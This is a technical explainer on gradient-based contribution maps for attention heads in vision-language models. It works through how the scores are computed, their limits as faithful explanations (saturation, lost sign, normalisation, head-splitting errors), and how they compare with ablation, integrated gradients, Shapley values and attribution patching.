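# Contribution maps for attention heads in multimodal transformers: what they measure and how far they can be trusted as explanations

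## Attention heads in models that read images and text

A contribution map is a grid that shows how strongly each attention head in a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, affects one word of the network's answer. Attention heads are small units that run in parallel, and each copies information from some positions in a text to others. Each row of the grid represents a layer of the network, each cell in the row represents a head, and the cell's colour shows the size of that head's effect. Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, drew such maps for vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take an image as input, and used them to explain hallucinations. They use "hallucination" to mean a conclusion that conflicts with the image or with the model's own chain of reasoning.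 For example, a model hallucinates if it describes a blue bus as red, or if it works out "blue" step by step and then answers "red".

### From image to tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A vision-language model (VLM) needs a second network to turn pictures into vectors too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A vision encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a feature vector for each one. A two-layer network then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring features into a single vector, the same length as the language model's text vectors. The language model processes these image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence, using the same layers for both.

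Image tokens can easily outnumber text tokens. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave each model a budget of 448 by 448 pixels per image, which produced roughly 192 image tokens in Qwen3-VL and 256 in InternVL3.5, another family of open VLMs. A one-line question adds perhaps twenty text tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over such a prompt would therefore put most of it on the image, even if it had no special role in vision.

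Qwen3-VL has a second route for passing image information into the language model. It takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the vectors at the image positions in the language model's first three layers. This step does not involve the language model's attention heads, so a map of their contributions cannot show it.

### What one head computes

Inside a layer, the model holds one vector for each of the $N$ tokens. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. Each head has three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and multiplying $X$ by them produces a query, a key and a value for every token. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value is the content that the head will copy if the match is good. In the notation of Lu and colleagues, with the layer and head indices left out, the head computes

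$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad V = XW_V, \qquad O = AV.$$

The product of queries and keys gives a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one. If a token's scores against three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, its attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Models that generate text also block attention to later positions, so each row covers only the current token and those before it.

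The matrix $A$ holds these attention weights. In $O = AV$, row $i$ of $O$ is an average of the value vectors, weighted by row $i$ of $A$. When people say that a head "looks at" the image, they mean that a large share of the weight in some row of $A$ falls on image tokens.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this computation has two separable halves. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head draws from. The value matrix and an output matrix (described below) determine what information the head takes from those tokens and in what form it passes that information on. Two heads can therefore deliver different information about the same picture, such as colour from one and position from the other, even when their attention patterns $A$ are identical.

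### From heads to the residual stream

A layer has many heads, and the model has to combine their outputs. The usual description joins the outputs of all $H$ heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$:

$$Y = \mathrm{Concat}\big(O^{(1)}, \ldots, O^{(H)}\big)\, W_O .$$

This way of writing it hides the separate heads, but Elhage and colleagues show that a little algebra brings them back. Cut $W_O$ into $H$ blocks of rows, one block $W_O^{(h)}$ for each head, and the same product becomes a sum:

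$$Y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} O^{(h)}\, W_O^{(h)} .$$

The two formulas give the same numbers. The sum lets us speak of one head's contribution, since each head supplies its own term and the layer adds the terms up. Each slice of the joined vector belongs to a single head before the projection, but the projection mixes all the heads into every coordinate of $Y$, so slicing $Y$ into $H$ equal pieces would not recover the individual heads.

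The layer then adds $Y$ to what was already there. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, from the bottom of the network to the top. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) has a compact formula for what one layer does to this vector. For a single token, and without the indices for layer and position, it comes to

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)} + m .$$

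Here $a^{(h)}$ is the term from head $h$, the token's row of $O^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$, and $m$ is the output of the layer's MLP, which transforms each position separately. The final vector at any position is thus the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs in every layer added to it.

The heads' outputs sum exactly in the residual stream, but their effects generally do not add up. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard layout, in which the MLP takes its input from the stream after the heads have written to it, and later layers take theirs from the whole running sum. All of these blocks are nonlinear. A change to one head in layer 5 changes the queries, keys and values in layer 6, and so on through the later layers. A normalisation step before each block also rescales the stream, so the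 weight of any one term depends on the size of all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations for simplicity, but working models include it.

By the middle of the network, the residual stream vector at a text position may also contain information that an earlier head copied there from the image. A later head can therefore pick up visual information even when it puts all its attention weight on text positions.

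A typical grid is large. Qwen3-VL-8B, a mid-sized model, has 36 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,152 cells, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token. The language models on which the Qwen3-VL series builds range from 448 heads in the smallest to 6,016 in the largest, calculated from the layer and head counts in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The heads are less separate than they look in a grid. The same report lists 32 sets of queries per layer for the 8B model but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each group of four heads shares keys and values. The heads in a group differ in their queries and in the block of $W_O$ that carries their output to the stream.

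### From the residual stream to a word

To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary (151,669 of them in Qwen3). This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. A softmax over all the logits then converts them into next-token probabilities. Because each probability depends on all the logits, a head can make "red" more probable by raising the logit of "red" or by lowering the logit of "blue".

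Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model did on a chosen target token $t^{\star}$. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(t^{\star}).$$

A probability of 0.9 for the target word gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The researcher has to choose the target word. For a hallucinated answer, it could be the wrong word the model produced or the right word it missed, and the same head can affect the losses for those two words in opposite ways.

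A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when one number inside the model changes slightly and everything else upstream stays fixed. Gradients are popular for scoring components because software can compute them for all heads in a single backward pass. Each cell of a contribution map shows the size of the gradient with respect to a multiplier on one head's output.

Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as a measure of sensitivity and warn that it can saturate. When a model gives a word a probability of 0.999, a small change to any head barely affects the loss, even if removing that head would change the word.

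### Looking, effect and reason

Suppose a VLM answers "red" to a question about the colour of a bus, and the map shows one bright cell in layer 20. A reader could infer at least three things from that cell. The first is that this head drew on the image tokens that cover the bus. The second is that changing the head's output would change the answer. The third, and strongest, is that the model answered "red" because this head retrieved the colour from the image.

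The evidence for where a head attends is its attention matrix $A$, which anyone with access to the model can read. A contribution map contains no attention weights, so a bright cell alone is no evidence that the head attended there. According to Park and colleagues, attention shows where a head reads from but not what its output passes on to later layers. For example, a head may put most of its weight on the bus and copy value vectors that nothing downstream uses.

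Supporting a claim about a head's effect requires changing something and measuring the result. The standard method is ablation, which means removing the head's output, or replacing it with an average, and running the model again. The gradient predicts the result of such a test for very small changes, but the prediction may not hold for large ones.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. The paper's running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict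 refusal, this shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something earlier in the network could be driving both. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would hold on new kinds of prompt.

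Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too strict in one respect for a network on a computer. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, switching off one head the second time and keeping everything else equal, to see what that edit does to that answer. The comparison does not show why. The answer may change because the head carried the colour of a bus in the image, or because removing the head pushed the residual stream into a state that was rare in later layers' training. The answer may also stay the same because another head carried the colour too. Ablation alone does not distinguish these cases, and a map made from gradients without any ablation is even weaker evidence.

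### Faithful and plausible explanations

Claims about the reason for a model's output are explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

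They argue that people cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool because sensible-looking highlights go together with correct answers, but the highlights never reflect what the model used. The same could happen with attention heads. If an answer gets a colour wrong and the map is dim among heads labelled "perception", the map fits what most people would expect of a visual mistake, but meeting that expectation does not show that the map reflects what the model used.

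Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating a heatmap as a set of claims and testing them. Erasing the parts that the map marks as important should change the decision, and erasing the parts it marks as unimportant should not. They had maps over input words in mind, but the test applies directly to attention heads. They also note the underlying assumption that the parts contribute independently of one another, but do not endorse it. There is good reason to doubt it for attention heads, because each layer depends heavily on the ones below.

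They do not expect any method to pass such tests everywhere. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it will always be inaccurate for some inputs, and one counterexample proves little about a method's usefulness. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which can vary between models, tasks and even similar inputs. For example, a contribution map could explain one-word answers about colour fairly well but the last line of a long geometry solution poorly.

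## How a contribution map is computed and what one number in it means

Lu and colleagues describe how they compute their maps in a supplement to the paper, an earlier version of which was titled *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control* (2025). They attach an adjustable control to every attention head, calculate how the loss on one word would respond to a slight change in each control, and colour each head's cell by the size of that response. The calculation is simple, but several choices in it affect what a bright cell can mean.

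### Gates, loss and one backward pass

The dial is a gate, a number that multiplies the head's output. Every gate equals 1, so the model gives the same answer as it would without them. Lu and colleagues change neither the model's weights nor the gates, which they use only to calculate a derivative with respect to each one. By contrast, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, train the gates and use the results to sort heads into those that facilitate a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it.

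Next, the researcher picks one step of the model's answer and a target token $t^{\star}$ for that step. The input at that step is the image, the question and every word the model has written so far. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy for $t^{\star}$ at this step alone.

One backward pass then gives two numbers for head $h$ in layer $l$, the signed sensitivity $S$ and the importance $I$:

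$$S^{(l,h)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g^{(l,h)}}\bigg|_{g=1}, \qquad I^{(l,h)} = \big|S^{(l,h)}\big|.$$

If $S$ is negative, turning the head up slightly would lower the loss and make the target token more probable. Lu and colleagues call such a head helpful for that token, and a head with positive $S$ harmful. These labels apply whether or not the target is correct, so if the target is a wrong word that the model produced, the helpful heads are those that supported it. The heatmaps show $I$, and keeping $S$ as well is optional. Scoring the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by removing them one at a time would instead take 1,152 extra runs for every token.

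The derivative treats the words already written as fixed input, so it ignores any part a head played in choosing them. Suppose a model is given an image of a blue bus, writes "the bus is red" in its reasoning, and then answers "red". A map for the final "red" may be brightest at heads that copied the word from the reasoning text. The head that misread the image a hundred tokens earlier could be dark, because the wrong word is now part of the input. A map for the first wrong word would be more informative. In the paper's opening illustration, Lu and colleagues analyse the first position where the hallucination emerges.

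The last step turns raw scores into shares. Lu and colleagues describe two ways to do it, one dividing by the total for the head's own layer and the other by the total for the whole model:

$$\tilde{I}_{\text{layer}}^{(l,h)} = \frac{I^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{h'} I^{(l,h')}}, \qquad \tilde{I}_{\text{global}}^{(l,h)} = \frac{I^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_{h'} I^{(l',h')}}.$$

Sorting the shares from largest to smallest ranks the heads for that token. A researcher can rank them over a longer stretch of text by first combining the raw scores of several tokens.

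### A pruning score applied to one token

Scoring the parts of a network by relevance is much older than vision-language models. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky proposed a measure of how critical each unit is to a network's performance, in order to trim the least relevant units and to understand the network's behaviour.

Lu and colleagues take their version from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* by Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), who wanted to know how many heads a trained model could lose. Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 if the head is present and 0 if it is absent, and define the head's importance as

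$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|.$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over examples $x$ from a dataset. The mask variable plays the same role as the gate, so the main difference from a contribution map is the averaging.

Michel and colleagues tested the score on two models. One translated English into French and had 6 layers, with 16 heads per layer in each of its three types of attention. The other was BERT, a 12-layer text model with 12 heads per layer, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked all the heads by $I_h$ and removed a tenth of the total at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could remove 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, and beyond that it fell sharply. They also tried ranking heads by how much performance changed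 when they removed each one alone, but this took longer and gave worse results, so the gradient score was a good guide to which heads they could remove from these models.

The translation model tolerated losing some kinds of heads much better than others. Removing more than 60% of the heads that carry information from the English sentence to the French one ruined the output. The model still produced reasonable translations when only 20% of the heads that work within a single language were left.

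The score also works on much larger models. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, applied it to OPT-66B, a language model with 4,608 heads, because removing the heads one at a time would have taken too much computation. They averaged the loss over all the tokens of each correct answer, and then over the examples in each of 14 datasets. Average accuracy hardly changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads.

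These experiments remove the heads with the lowest scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, removed the highest-scoring heads instead. They trained BERT on five tasks at once, scored the heads on each task, and removed the top 30% for each. On one task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 57.5%. Removing random heads lowered it only to 85.1%. So heads with a high average score over a dataset do tend to matter for the task.

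Lu and colleagues describe their score as the single-sample version of this one. The reason to drop the average is to make the map specific to one example. A head that matters in one example out of a hundred has a low average score, but it may be the brightest cell in the map for that example. The pruning results offer less support for a single-example map, though, because an average can rank heads well even if the individual scores are poor. Errors in different directions partly cancel out over a large dataset.

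The absolute value also loses its original purpose when the score is computed for a single token. Michel and colleagues found it crucial because a head can help on some examples and hurt on others, and these contributions would otherwise cancel in the average. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026), which recomputes the score at each stage of training, gives the same justification. With a single token, there are no other examples to cancel against, so the absolute value only discards the sign.

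### The head's output times the gradient

The definition of $S$ mentions a gate that nobody ever turns, but the gate drops out of the formula. Let $o_i$ be the head's output vector at token position $i$. With the gate in place, the rest of the model receives $\tilde{o}_i = g\,o_i$. By the chain rule,

$$S = \sum_i o_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde{o}_i}.$$

At $g = 1$, $\tilde{o}_i$ equals $o_i$, so $S$ is the sum of the entrywise products of the head's output and the gradient of the loss at that output. Michel and colleagues derive the same expression for their score. If a head outputs $(2, -1)$ at one position and the gradient there is $(-0.3, 0.1)$, that position contributes $-0.6 - 0.1 = -0.7$.

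A cell can therefore be dark for several reasons. The head may have output very little, or the loss may have been insensitive to anything in that part of the model. The head may also have output a large vector in a direction that doesn't affect the target word, in which case the products cancel or are all zero.

The score sums over positions $i$ because one gate scales the head's output at all of them. A single cell therefore combines the head's effects at the image tokens, the question and the reasoning so far. A bright cell on a map for the word "red" does not show that the head acted at the position where the model wrote "red". Effects at different positions can also cancel, because the absolute value comes after the sum. If a head contributes $-0.5$ through one image token and $+0.5$ through the last word of the question, its score is zero.

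The formula has no separate term for attention weights. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, point out that a head focused on a few tokens and a head that spreads its attention widely can get similar scores if their outputs are similar. After they pruned BERT by this score, it misclassified a film-review sentence. Some of the removed heads had attended strongly to words that carried the sentiment, while some of the remaining heads attended to uninformative words. They conclude that the score misses something important, but a heatmap of attention on one sentence is weak evidence for that, since a head can attend to a word without affecting the answer. Their pruning results are better evidence. The pruned models improved by up to 15.2% when they added a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is.

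### Two heads and a curved loss

A small example shows how the score behaves. Suppose a model has to choose between "red" and "blue", the target is "red", and only two heads matter. Let $z$ be the margin, the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue", with

$$z = 3g_1 - g_2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-z}\right).$$

Head 1 adds 3 to the margin $z$ and head 2 subtracts 1. With two candidates, the probability of "red" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is cross-entropy. With both gates at 1, the margin is 2, the probability of "red" is 0.881 and the loss is 0.127.

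The loss changes with the margin at a rate of $-(1 - 0.881)$, or $-0.119$. Multiplying by each head's effect on the margin gives the scores:

$$S_1 = 3 \times (-0.119) = -0.358, \qquad S_2 = -1 \times (-0.119) = +0.119.$$

Head 1 supports "red" and head 2 opposes it. Their importances are 0.358 and 0.119, so a global map shows 75% and 25%.

Lu and colleagues connect $S$ to a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line. If a gate changes by $\Delta g$, the loss changes by roughly $S\,\Delta g$. Removing a head means $\Delta g = -1$, so the predicted change in loss is $-S$. The table compares this estimate with the actual change.

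| Change | New margin | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn head 1 up by 1% | 2.03 | −0.0036 | −0.0035 |
| Turn head 1 up by 30% | 2.9 | −0.107 | −0.073 |
| Remove head 1 | −1 | +0.358 | +1.186 |
| Remove head 2 | 3 | −0.119 | −0.078 |

The estimate is almost exact for a 1% change but too small by a factor of more than three for the removal of head 1. The loss curve gets steeper as the margin falls, so a straight line drawn at $z = 2$ understates the damage from losing a supporter and overstates the benefit of losing an opponent. The 30% row matters because Lu and colleagues, whose method the maps accompany, multiply the output of their reasoning heads by 1.3 in two of their three models and by 1.4 in the third. Even a change of that size can be too large for the estimate to be accurate.

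Choi and colleagues limit how wrong the estimate can be by proving that the loss increase from removing heads is at most the sum of the heads' importance scores plus a second term, which grows with the square of the size of each head's output. They expect the first term to dominate in normal models, but it does not in the two-head example. There, the same reasoning bounds the loss increase from removing head 1 at $0.358 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3^2 = 1.483$, and the second term accounts for 1.125 of that.

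Head 1 ranks above head 2 by either measure in this example. *HydraHead* (2026) similarly treats attribution patching, a related method that also relies on a straight-line approximation, as accurate enough to pick out the top heads but not to measure the size of their effects. Even a ranking needs enough numerical precision. *HydraHead* computes its scores in fp16, a 16-bit number format, because the coarser bf16 format could make heads with different effects indistinguishable.

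Scores also go out of date when the model changes. Removing head 1 lowers the margin to $-1$, where the loss curve is much steeper. Head 2's score then rises from 0.119 to 0.731, although its output is unchanged. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) makes the same point about pruning and recommends recalculating the scores after every removal. A map of the intact model is therefore weak evidence of how the remaining heads would behave if some high-scoring heads were missing.

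### What the absolute value hides

On the map, the two heads in the example look like a strong contributor and a weaker one. The map doesn't show that they have opposite effects on the answer, or that the model would be more confident in "red" without head 2. If the correct answer were "blue", head 2 would be the head that supported it.

Heads that suppress the correct answer are common enough to distort a ranking that ignores sign. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads involved in inferring a rule from examples in the prompt. It distinguishes "writers", which support the correct answer, from "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task. For one family of rules, ranking heads by the size of their effect, ignoring sign, found 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the other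 family, it found 1 of 13 cancellers and 16 of 27 writers. The assumption that top-ranked heads support the answer would therefore have been mostly wrong for the first family and mostly right for the second. These rankings used the measured effects of removing heads instead of gradients, but taking absolute values discards the sign in both cases.

The backward pass produces $S$ before anyone takes its absolute value, so a map could show support in one colour and opposition in another with no extra computation. Without this distinction, a reader can conclude only that the loss was sensitive to the head when its cell is bright.

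### Confidence and the choice of word

Suppose another part of the model, such as an MLP, adds 4 to the margin. The two heads' outputs don't change, but $z$ rises to 6 and the probability of "red" is now 0.9975. The scores shrink by a factor of about 48, to $-0.0074$ and $+0.0025$.

This follows from how the loss works with any number of candidate words. Let $u_v$ be the rate at which turning up a head's gate raises the logit of word $v$, and let $p$ be the probability of the target word. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss gives

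$$S = -(1 - p)\,\big(u_{t^{\star}} - \bar{u}\big),$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the head's average effect on all the other words, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1 - p$ is the same for every head. As the model becomes certain of the target, it approaches zero and takes every raw score with it. This is the saturation that Ferrando and colleagues warn about.

Comparing raw scores between two answers is therefore risky. If all the scores in one map are low, the heads may have contributed less, or the model may have given the word a higher probability. Global normalisation removes the common factor, so the two heads still get 75% and 25% when the margin is 6. But the normalised map doesn't show that the raw scores were tiny.

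The factor matters again when a researcher combines several tokens. Lu and colleagues describe adding the scores before normalising, which gives uncertain tokens far more weight. For example, a two-word answer might have a margin of 2 for the first word, with the two heads' shares at 75% and 25%, and a margin of 6 for the second, with shares of 25% and 75%. Averaging the shares would give 50% each, but adding the raw scores and then normalising gives 74% and 26%, almost the same as for the first word alone. A map of a whole sentence made this way mostly shows the heads' contributions to the words the model predicted with least confidence.

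The choice of target also matters. If the researcher uses "blue" instead of "red" as the target in the original example, both scores change sign and become 7.4 times larger. With only two candidates, each head's share of the total importance stays the same. With three or more, the shares can change a lot. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 60%, "blue" 35% and "green" 5%. Turning up head A raises the logit of "red" and lowers that of "blue" by equal amounts, and turning up head B raises only the logit of "green", by the same amount. For the same image, question and model computation, head A gets 94% of the total importance and head B gets 6% when the target is "red", but head A gets 21% and head B gets 79% when the target is "green".

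A reader needs to know which word a map is for, and whether the model chose that word or should have chosen it. Lu and colleagues do not name the target token or the type of normalisation in their written analyses of the four published cases.

### Shares within a layer and across the model

Layer-wise normalisation measures only how much each head mattered relative to the other heads in the same layer. The shares in every layer add up to 100%, however much the layer as a whole affected the answer. If the two heads from the example were each the only head in their layer, both would get 100%, although one has three times the raw score of the other. In a realistic model with 32 heads per layer, the average share is 3.1% in every layer, however influential the layer is.

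A layer-wise map cannot show that the deep layers contributed more than the shallow ones. Comparing two such maps also cannot show that a whole layer became more active after a change to the model, because if one head in the layer gets brighter, others have to get darker. Michel and colleagues also normalise within layers, but they divide by the square root of the sum of squares. If both heads in the example are in the same layer, this gives 0.95 and 0.32, which are not percentages of a total.

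Global normalisation keeps the comparison between layers, but it may make shallow heads look more important than they are. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compares gradient size with the measured effect of removing heads, in small four-layer models trained to sort or reverse sequences. On the sorting task, averaged over ten training runs, gradients were largest in the second layer and less than a third as large in the last. The second layer also contained many heads with large gradients and little causal effect, which the paper calls "bloats". Heads with small gradients and a large effect were concentrated in the last layer. These are toy models, and the gradients are for the heads' weights rather than for gates on their outputs, so the pattern may not carry over to a VLM. If it does, it would affect how contribution maps are interpreted, because their users often associate shallow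 heads with "perception" and deep ones with "reasoning".

Normalisation also complicates comparisons between a map of the original model and a map of the same model with amplified heads. The formula multiplies the head's output by the gradient, so making the output 30% larger makes the score 30% larger if nothing else changes. In the two-head example, multiplying head 1's output by 1.3 raises its global share from 75% to 80%, even though its raw score falls from 0.358 to 0.203 because the model becomes more confident. The scaling alone makes the cell brighter, so the brighter cell is no evidence that the head has started to do something new.

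### Splitting the heads after the output projection

The supplement's wording raises some doubt about whether each gate multiplies the output of one head, as we have assumed so far. Lu and colleagues write that they take the layer's attention output "after attention and output projection", reshape it into $H$ blocks of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, and multiply each block by a gate. But the output projection mixes the heads, as the previous section explained, so a gate at that point would scale a slice of the layer's combined output.

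The difference can be large enough to reverse a result. Take a layer with two heads that output one number each, 2 for head A and 1 for head B. Let the projection turn head A's number into the vector $(2, 2)$ and head B's into $(1, -1)$, so the layer's output is their sum, $(3, 1)$. Suppose the gradient of the loss at that output is $(-0.1, 0.3)$. Multiplying each head's own vector by the gradient gives the correct scores:

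$$S_A = 2(-0.1) + 2(0.3) = +0.4, \qquad S_B = 1(-0.1) - 1(0.3) = -0.4.$$

Head A works against the target and head B supports it. Cutting the output $(3, 1)$ into two slices gives $3 \times (-0.1) = -0.3$ for the first and $1 \times 0.3 = +0.3$ for the second. A map that labelled these slices "head A" and "head B" would have both signs wrong. The two methods give the same signed total for the layer, zero here, because both split the same output vector. They differ in how much of that total they assign to each head, which is what the cells of a map are supposed to show.

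Other users of the score avoid the problem. Choi and colleagues define it on the heads' outputs before the projection, and Bansal and colleagues remove a head by zeroing its output before the projection. Michel and colleagues use a formula in which each head's term includes its own part of the output matrix, which is also correct because each term is then a full-length vector belonging to one head. This formula may explain the supplement's wording. Someone following it could reasonably say that the gate comes after the projection, but would then have to keep $H$ separate full-length vectors instead of cutting their sum into $H$ pieces.

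The supplement places the gate after the projection, but it describes a head's contribution as a vector of $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, which is the size before the projection. For the amplification method, Lu and colleagues state clearly that they multiply the heads' outputs before the projection, so this inconsistency does not affect their accuracy results. Splitting the projected output into heads would be an easy mistake to make in code. In their notation, the number of heads times $d_{\text{head}}$ equals the length of the layer's output, so the reshaping would run without an error and produce a plausible grid.

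The first version of the paper links to an anonymous code repository. The supplement says the gates use "forward hooks", small functions that intercept a component's output while the model runs, but the text does not specify which component they attach to. A hook on the whole attention block would usually receive the output after projection, while one placed just before the projection would receive the separate heads. The objection rests on the supplement's wording, and the code that drew the maps may well split the heads in the right place. Anyone reproducing the maps should check where the code splits them first, because if it follows the supplement's wording, the cells do not correspond to attention heads.

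## How other attribution formulas score the same head

Even if the gates multiply the right vectors, a cell's brightness depends on the attribution formula, and other formulas can give the same head a much larger or smaller score. In the earlier two-head example, where $z = 3g_1 - g_2$ and the target is "red", head 1's credit for lowering the loss ranges from 0.358 to 1.186, depending on the formula.

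### Four scores for two heads

With two heads there are only four combinations to run:

| Heads running | Margin $z$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.127 |
| Head 1 only | 3 | 0.049 |
| Head 2 only | −1 | 1.313 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.693 |

Head 1's gradient score, 0.358, comes from the first row alone. Its removal score, 1.186, is the difference in loss between the first and third rows.

Integrated gradients averages the slope over a path from a baseline to the actual state. If all the gates rise together from 0 to 1, head $h$ gets

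$$\mathrm{IG}_h = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g_h}\bigg|_{\text{all gates}=t} dt .$$

The minus sign makes the score positive for a head that lowers the loss. On this path the margin is $2t$, and the slope for head 1 falls from 1.5 to 0.358, with an average of 0.849. In practice, programs approximate the integral by summing a few steps. With five steps, the version of the formula in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.738, so a coarse sum can still be quite inaccurate.

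Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Start with no heads, switch them on one by one, and record how much each lowers the loss when it joins. The Shapley value is the average over all $n!$ possible orders $\pi$:

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\mathcal{L}(\text{heads before } h) - \mathcal{L}(\text{those heads and } h)\Big].$$

Head 1 lowers the loss by 0.64 if it joins first and by 1.19 if it joins second, which averages to 0.915.

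| Measure | Head 1 | Head 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.358 | −0.119 | How fast would the loss fall if this head were slightly stronger? |
| Removal | 1.186 | −0.078 | How much worse would the loss be without this head alone? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.849 | −0.283 | What is this head's share of the total improvement if all heads fade in together? |
| Shapley value | 0.915 | −0.349 | What is its average share over every order of joining? |

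The scores differ because the loss curve is shallow at a margin of 2 and steeper below it. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both start from a model with no heads, and their scores for the two heads add up to the total reduction in loss, $0.693 - 0.127 = 0.566$. They divide it differently because integrated gradients raises both gates at the same rate along one path, while the Shapley value averages over two paths that switch on one head at a time.

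If we scored the margin instead of the loss, all four methods would give head 1 a score of 3 and head 2 a score of −1, because the margin is a linear function of the gates. In a real transformer, the later layers are nonlinear too, so the methods would still disagree.

The choice of formula matters less for a normalised map. Head 1's share of the total importance is 75% by both gradient and integrated gradients and 72% by Shapley value, but 94% by removal. The gradient and integrated gradients shares match exactly only because both heads act through the same margin.

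Scores that add up to the right total guarantee little about individual heads. Arora and colleagues discuss a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues on methods with two properties: the scores sum to the total change, and the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. Such methods can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to a local change. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

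Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute. The heads of Qwen3-VL-8B have $2^{1152}$ possible combinations, a number with 347 digits. Estimators use only a sample, but according to *AtMan* (2023), SHAP, a popular estimator that scores parts of the input, still needs several hundred thousand runs. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) take a related approach, switching off many groups of heads and fitting a regression to the results.

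### A second prompt as the baseline

All four scores compare the head with one that outputs nothing, which may never happen in normal use. Activation patching uses a more realistic comparison, the head's output on a second prompt, such as the same question with a picture of a blue bus. The researcher records that output, then runs the original prompt with it in place of the head's own output and measures the change in loss.

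This takes one run per head. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once with a gradient. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the estimate for a component $n$ as

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n},$$

where $x^{\text{clean}}$ is the original prompt, $x^{\text{noise}}$ is the second one, and the gradient comes from the original run. If we replace the head's output on the second prompt with zero, the formula becomes $-S$, the gate score with its sign reversed. A contribution map is therefore attribution patching with silence as the baseline.

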